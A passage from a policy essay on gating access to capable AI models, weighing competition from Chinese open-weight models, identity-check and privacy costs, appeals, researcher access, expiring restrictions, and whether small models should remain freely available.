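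Foreign customers can switch to other providers, and the cut-off of foreign users in June gave them a reason to. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese open models are gaining users abroad. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Price explains some of this, so looser access rules would not win back every customer. Banning the Chinese models in America would not remove the competitive threat either. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) points out that everyone else could still download them, and that American researchers would be at a disadvantage.

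Identity checks reduce applicants' privacy. A developer would have to hold identity documents for a great many honest applicants to catch a handful of malicious ones, and those documents would attract thieves. Hosted access also means that somebody else's servers process the user's data, which is awkward for a hospital with patient records or a bank with client accounts. They can avoid this by running an open model on their own computers.

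### Can better rules reduce these costs?

Several of these burdens come from how developers and governments restrict access, and better rules would reduce them. Most people benefit when lower access tiers allow a wide range of uses. If a developer blocks only dangerous requests, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5, a lawyer or a programmer can still do nearly everything useful without showing identification. The restrictions then mainly burden people whose honest work resembles an attack.

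Published criteria would let those people see what they need to qualify, and an appeal would catch some wrongful refusals. Having an outside reviewer decide appeals by a short deadline would be fairer than Anthropic's practice of deciding reapplications itself, especially when the applicant competes with the developer. An independent service could also check identity documents and give the developer only the result.

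Researchers need a separate way to get access to restricted models. NTIA recommended that the government help independent researchers get access to certain closed models, and suggested structured access where openness might be risky. An ordinary API is enough for testing how a model behaves, but studying its internal workings requires a gated download or a research API like the one Seger and colleagues propose.

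The timing calculation also suggests that a restriction should expire or need fresh justification once an equally capable open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches Mythos 5 on some cyber ranges, so keeping the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 from a small security firm protects the public less than it did in June, but hinders the firm just as much. The restriction still gives some protection because Kimi may be weaker on other tasks and an attacker has to find the hardware to run it. But the developer should have to make that case afresh rather than rely on its argument from launch.

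Better access rules do little to reduce dependence on the few organisations that decide who gets access. A French hospital with clear criteria to meet and a right of appeal would still rely on an American company, and on a government that has already switched off a model once.

### Should small models stay free?

Restricting ordinary small models would have most of these drawbacks and almost no benefit. People use these models offline, on cheap devices and with data they don't want to share. Equally capable models are already on many computers, so a new rule would stop few criminals. When NTIA assessed the added risk of larger models, it counted models with fewer than 10 billion parameters among the existing technologies it compared them with.

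This case for free access rests on small models' weak abilities and on the models already in circulation. But small size is only a rough sign of weak abilities, as biological design tools show, and NTIA notes that a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video. One of the best-documented harms from open models also involves small ones. People have used image generators, many of which run on a phone or laptop, to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues think the marginal risk from this use is considerable, but that it is generally too late to stop general-purpose models from spreading. They would instead act against versions tailored for abuse and against the platforms that distribute the pictures.

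A general small model usually gains a dangerous skill after larger open models already have it. If Epoch AI's older finding of a lag of a year or less held for hacking, a model with the skills that Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 would run on a consumer graphics card by about the spring of 2027. Restricting that small model would achieve little, because GLM-5.3, a larger open model, has been available since August. The small model would only free attackers from renting computers from a company that might notice them. To be useful, restrictions on a general skill need to come before the first open release of a model with that skill, whatever its size.

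A specialised model of any size can be the first to have a skill. A developer who trains a small model on dangerous pathogen data, or specifically to write exploits, cannot assume that an equivalent model is already available. It should test the model before publishing it, as it would a large one. Most developers of small chat models have no such data and would have nothing extra to do.
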